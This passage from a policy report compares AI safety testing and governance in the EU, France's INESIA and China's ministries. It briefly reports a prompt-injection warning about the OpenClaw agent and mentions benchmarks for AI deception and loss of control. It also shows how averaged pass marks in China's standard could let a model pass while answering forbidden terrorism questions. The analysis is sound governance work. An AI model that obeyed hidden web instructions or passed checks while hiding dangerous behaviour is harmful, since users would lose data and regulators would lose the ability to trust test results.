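Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. The wording allows this because it mainly covers harm that has already happened, and an agent that tries to break in and fails may cause none. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. After Three Mile Island, American regulators learned to study minor incidents because they could warn of major ones. A duty that starts only with serious harm would miss many of these warnings.

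OpenAI's silence does not clearly support the prediction that developers share less when they expect another agency to receive the material, because OpenAI could simply have feared a fine or thought nothing serious had happened. EU law also offers developers some reassurance that the American scheme lacks. Information that the AI Office collects about systems under its new powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, so an intelligence service should not receive it for spying.

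### How Europe got access to Mythos

The British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the European Union got access to a model of this family only in September. On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to the stronger Mythos 5 after several months of talks, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026). The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reports that ENISA would examine the model's cyber abilities and defences.

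BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the talks lasted five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Selected partners received Mythos 5 three months before ENISA did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). At the pace the British institute estimated in February, models' cyber abilities grow by more than half in three months, so ENISA's results would describe a model that newer ones might soon overtake.

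The delay can be explained without a conflict between European authorities. The Commission had no enforcement powers until August, and even then it may have been unable to demand a model that Anthropic was supplying to only a few approved organisations. The American government was also closely watching who received Mythos, and in June it briefly barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5. Anthropic also had its own security reasons for limiting access.

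ENISA, which helps European countries defend their networks, got access, but the AI Office has the legal power over developers and decides whether they have followed the AI Act. This could be a sensible division of labour, since ENISA understands cyberattacks and the AI Office can act on its findings. Both work at EU level, so they should be able to share results more easily than either could obtain secrets from a national intelligence service. But access under an agreement is less secure than access under a legal order, as the British institute found when it lost early access to American models for 17 days.

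### INESIA, an institute without a legal body

France has tried to combine security knowledge and testing skills at national level. In January 2025 it created INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. The institute links existing organisations without forming a new legal body, and two parts of the government steer it together.

| Organisation | What it brings |
|---|---|
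| General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), under the prime minister | Joint direction, and links to the security services |
| Directorate General for Enterprises, in the economy ministry | Joint direction, and links to industry |
| ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency | Knowledge of attacks on French networks |
| Inria, the national computer science institute | Research on AI |
| LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory | Measurement and product testing |
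| PEReN, a government centre of digital expertise | Technical analysis of online platforms for regulators |

Together these organisations have much of what a full evaluation needs. ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, can judge whether an attack in a simulation would work on a real network, LNE knows how to make a test repeatable, and Inria can follow changes in the models. ANSSI was already part of the SGDSN, one of the two bodies that direct INESIA, so the SGDSN has direct authority over the member with the most relevant threat knowledge.

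France also avoids part of the conflict that damaged NIST's encryption standards. ANSSI defends networks and does not spy, while other services break into foreign systems. President Obama's review group recommended a similar separation for the NSA, but the United States rejected it. A developer that shares a dangerous model with ANSSI has less reason to fear that the agency wants to use the model as a weapon. However, the intelligence services are not members of INESIA, and they know things about foreign attackers that ANSSI may not.

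The arrangement fits Busuioc's account of when agencies cooperate. Each member keeps its name, staff and tasks, so none has to surrender work to a new rival. It also saved France the time needed to pass a law and recruit staff for a new organisation. But INESIA has no legal existence of its own, so it cannot itself hire people or sign a contract with a developer. It depends on its members to lend staff, and they may put their older duties first when they are busy.

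Security funding does not necessarily pay for AI testing. The French Sénat, the upper house of parliament, put the SGDSN's 2026 budget at €318 million, €23 million more than the year before. That budget covers ANSSI and much else, including secure government communications, so it cannot be compared with the budgets of CAISI or the British institute.

INESIA's early work was mostly about methods. In July 2025 France and other members of an international network of AI institutes, including the European Commission, the United Kingdom and Singapore, tested how well AI agents resisted fraud, leaks of sensitive information and misuse in cyberattacks. The main purpose was to learn how to run such tests consistently in different countries and languages, not to decide whether a particular model was safe to release. This is useful groundwork, but it is much more limited than the British institute's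 regular tests of leading models.

The two directing bodies have different goals. The SGDSN protects the country, while the economy ministry wants French companies to grow, above all Mistral, the country's best-known AI developer. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in arguing that the AI Act should rely on codes of conduct for the most general models instead of strict rules. If INESIA found a dangerous ability in a Mistral model, the SGDSN might want to warn other governments before the economy ministry was ready. Neither body answers to the other, so a serious dispute would have to go to the prime minister.

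INESIA could not stop the release in any case. It cannot compel Mistral or a foreign developer to hand over a model, report an incident or fix a weakness. Under the AI Act, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, even when the developer is French. French authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers, and INESIA's experts could help the AI Office with an evaluation, but France would still decide how much of its security services' knowledge they could share.

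## China: several ministries with a claim on AI safety testing

Unlike the United States and the United Kingdom, China requires companies to test many AI services before offering them to the public. The compulsory test mostly checks whether a model produces content that is illegal or politically unacceptable in China. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, are largely voluntary, and institutes under several ministries have an interest in them.

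### Who controls what

The table draws mainly on Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese agencies that deal with AI.

| Body | Main powers over AI | Part in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, data and AI services | Requires registration and tests before release |
| Industry ministry | Oversees industrial uses and industry standards | Its academy, CAICT, tests models |
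| Science ministry | Funds research, advises the leadership and wrote early ethics principles | Mostly indirect |
| National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission) | Plans the economy and computing infrastructure | Coordinates AI policy between ministries |
| Public security ministry | Runs the police | Its research institute helps write testing standards |
| Ministry of State Security | Gathers foreign intelligence | Takes part in tests related to software flaws |
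| Commerce ministry | Controls foreign trade | Issued draft export controls on AI technologies in October 2026 |

The CAC also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. Xi Jinping used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does. This gives the CAC more direct access to the leadership than most ministries have.

The planning commission had little to do with AI policy until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Chinese leaders were alarmed by how far ahead the United States seemed to be. They apparently asked the commission to coordinate the ministries, though they never announced this. Sheehan has heard that one of the commission's vice-chairs leads a working group, but could not confirm it.

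### Seven signatures on one set of rules

Chinese ministries often issue rules together when a subject falls under several of them. The CAC alone published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, but seven agencies signed the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, published that July. The CAC signed first, followed by the planning commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. Each enforces the measures within its existing responsibilities.

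The measures require a security assessment from any public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, but the final version only requires effective steps to improve the data. It also exempts models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so a developer can keep a very capable model inside its own laboratory without an assessment.

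The additional signatories may have pushed for these changes, since several of them want the AI industry to grow, or the leadership itself may have wanted milder rules. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which the balance between control and growth shifts with China's view of its own technology and economy, and in mid-2023 China thought it was behind.

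The CAC and four other agencies issued a rule on AI companions in April 2026. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares it with the December draft. The agencies narrowed the rule to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and dropped a requirement that a person take over the conversation when, for example, a user talks about suicide. Here too, either a ministry or the companies could have asked for the changes.

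### The required assessment, step by step

The 2023 measures do not explain how to test a model. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, supplied the details in February 2024, and a national standard based on that document took effect on 1 November 2025. CNCERT, the CAC's cybersecurity response centre, and the public security ministry's research institute helped draft the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which have to pass the test, also helped write it.

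The provider normally tests its own service. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) required companies to submit their assessment report when registering a service with the authorities. Regulators and outside testers can also use the methods in the new standard.

1. **Check the training data.** The provider samples each source and rejects it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". People then inspect at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and must find at least 96% acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.
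2. **Write the questions.** One bank has at least 2,000 questions that might draw out risky answers. A second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third has at least 500 that it should answer. The provider updates all three every month.
3. **Test the answers.** People judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the first bank, and software judges at least 1,000. Both checks have to find at least 90% of the answers free of the listed risks.
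4. **Test the refusals.** The provider draws at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of the others.

The third bank includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model cannot pass by refusing all political questions. The provider must also have a procedure for repeating its assessment after an important update.

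The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

The pass marks apply to the whole sample, so a model can fail badly on one subject and still pass. Suppose the first bank has 2,000 questions, including 50 about terrorism, the minimum for that risk. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave unacceptable answers to only those 25 would score 97.5%.

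The refusal test might not catch it either. With 20 questions on terrorism in a bank of 500, a sample of 300 would contain about 12. If the model answered all 12 and refused everything else, its refusal rate would be 96%, just above the pass mark. An average makes some sense for a regulator that wants to reduce forbidden content online, but it is much less suitable for weapons, where one good answer to the wrong person could be enough to cause harm.

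### How far the tests cover dangerous abilities

The standard's list of 31 risks does not include cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons by name. Instructions for making a weapon could count as content that endangers national security, so a careful provider might include questions about weapons. But the standard tests only what a model will say, so a model that refuses to answer passes even if it has dangerous abilities. The standard includes no test of ability like the British institute's simulated network attacks.

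The 2024 document included an instruction for providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but no test questions or pass mark for these dangers. The requirements in the 2025 standard omit this instruction.

The CAC's mission is the most likely reason for these gaps. According to Sheehan, it focused on political content for most of the past five years and has broadened its focus only in the last two or so. In September 2025, TC260 and CNCERT published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers the risk of people losing control of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework is not binding but could preview future standards. A third version followed a year later, and the consultancy Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the CAC had also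 warned about loss of control and the use of AI in biology.

The industry ministry's academy, CAICT, has its own tests. Its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks, according to AI Safety in China. In 2025 CAICT published results only on coding models and on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It has usually left out the names of the models, so a hospital or bank could not use the results to choose one.

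Companies volunteer for these tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation to register, with testing in June and July and certificates afterwards. A company with a worrying model could stay away. Even so, a state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient protection against misuse for cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

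Concordia AI also tests models itself. In August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so private groups and foreign governments can provide a second check, but only after release.

In March 2026 TC260 created a working group on AI safety, which gives the agencies a common place to discuss testing methods. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, leads the group, and its vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, the public security ministry's institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. At its May meeting, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The group can agree on how to measure a danger, but it cannot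 decide which ministry should act when a model exceeds a limit.

### An association in place of an institute

By 2024, other governments' AI safety institutes had begun to form an international network without China. Foreign contacts told Chinese experts that China would need its own institute to be considered for the network's first meeting that November. Some of the experts then lobbied the government to create one. Sheehan was told that parts of the bureaucracy competed to own it.

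The government chose an association of existing institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as China's apparent equivalent of the foreign AI safety institutes and a way to "take a seat at the table". It is not formally part of the government, though Sheehan and others heard that it comes under the planning commission.

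CnAISDA's members include Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, both of which can test models for dangerous abilities. It is unclear whether the association adds to the powers they already had. It has no known authority to demand an unreleased model or delay a launch, so it can offer foreign governments its members' expertise but cannot promise that a Chinese developer will cooperate. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the association has reissued a set of company safety commitments under its own name, but without DeepSeek.

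France also built INESIA from existing bodies, and this arrangement is attractive in both countries because no member has to give up its work. Rivalry is a plausible reason for China's choice, and the one Sheehan's contacts suggest. Another is that China had only a few months to prepare something for Paris. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give prominent scientists and policy experts much of the credit for the association, which they think still faces substantial challenges at home.

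### Reporting incidents and responding to them

China has general rules on cybersecurity incidents but few that are specific to AI. Since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious incident to the police and the authority that supervises their industry. Most other network operators have four hours and report to the CAC's provincial office. Under an earlier rule, software makers have two days to tell the industry ministry about a flaw in their products. An attack that used AI could therefore produce reports to several bodies, but none of these rules requires the reports to say whether an AI model was involved.

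TC260 published guidelines in September 2025 on how to classify AI emergencies, grade their severity and respond to them. AI Safety in China points out that the guidelines do not explicitly address the dangers of frontier models. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that autumn mentioned AI but gave developers no new duties.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can run on their own computers, spread quickly in China in early 2026, and several agencies responded. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions were insecure. In mid-March CNCERT explained how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", warning that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing it safely.

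These bodies may have wanted to be seen to act, but their overlap did little obvious harm. Each noticed something different, and the state security ministry's manual drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote. Public warnings make cooperation easy, though, because an agency that publishes one keeps the credit and takes nothing from the others, and in this case nobody had to decide whether to ban the software.

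### Fragmented authority

The best-known theory of how Chinese ministries deal with each other is now called fragmented authoritarianism. It comes from Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy decisions, including those on oil exploration and the Three Gorges dam. They found that authority below the top leaders was divided among ministries and provinces. Bodies of equal rank could not give each other orders, so anyone who wanted a project had to bargain with everyone who could obstruct it. Policy tended to move slowly and in small steps unless a senior leader intervened.

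The history of China's AI rules only partly fits this account. The rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) took years. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes how concern about face-swapping videos moved through the bureaucracy from 2017 to 2020 while regulators took stopgap measures, and general rules took effect only in 2023. But the same bureaucracy finalized its draft measures on generative AI in about three months. ChatGPT had made the subject urgent for the leadership, which probably explains more of the difference than any change in relations between ministries.

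*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes Chinese AI rulemaking as a funnel. Events and party ideology set the general direction, scholars and companies propose ideas, and the bureaucracy turns some of them into rules. Agencies have the most influence at the narrow end, over the rules' wording and enforcement.

The leadership also moves work from one agency to another. In 2023 it created the National Data Administration under the planning commission to encourage the use of data, which took some power from the CAC, an agency that had concentrated on regulating data. The new body's first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a compromise. The science ministry led the early work on ethics reviews, but the industry ministry took the lead on the final rules in 2025. By then the leadership had reorganised the science ministry around long-term strategy, so it may have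 lost interest in the reviews rather than been forced to give them up.

The legal scholar Angela Zhang describes a less gradual pattern in *High Wire* (2024), her book on how China regulates technology companies. Agencies may leave an industry alone for years while the leadership wants growth. When the leadership's attitude changes, they hurry to punish the same companies, partly to show loyalty. The crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, and the softer approach after ChatGPT, fit this pattern well. If Zhang is right, Chinese agencies could suddenly start demanding tests for dangerous abilities after an accident or a leader's speech.

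Most of this is inference. China rarely publishes ministries' objections to each other's drafts, so comparing drafts with final texts shows that rules changed but not who changed them. Sheehan calls parts of his account informed speculation because turf wars are hard to see from outside. For instance, the evidence for the planning commission's coordinating role comes from private conversations and from its place as the second signatory of major rules since mid-2023. The evidence for competition over CnAISDA comes from what a few people told foreign researchers.

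### The commerce ministry's export controls

The commerce ministry took on a larger role in 2026. From June it led closed talks with the planning commission and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu on restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

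Officials had good reasons to disagree about open-weight models. These models win China goodwill and customers abroad and put pressure on expensive American products, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains. But they also give foreign competitors and criminals the same technology. Xi supported both openness and control in a speech that summer, which left the ministries to decide how to balance the two.

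On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or central government functions, according to state-media outlet Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The commerce ministry called the revision routine, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

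The CAC did not issue the draft, although it has the most experience of regulating models. This is weak evidence that it lost a dispute, because the commerce and science ministries have long managed the list together. Exporters of restricted technologies need a licence, and the licence review includes a technical examination, so the two ministries may gain their own reason to examine models. They would mainly check whether a technology is too valuable or sensitive to export, rather than whether criminals could use it to attack a hospital.

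Concordia AI concluded that the controls would not end open-weight releases. Some developers have taken their own precautions. By mid-September Zhipu was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and in October Concordia reported that the Kimi models had new limits on offensive cyber work.
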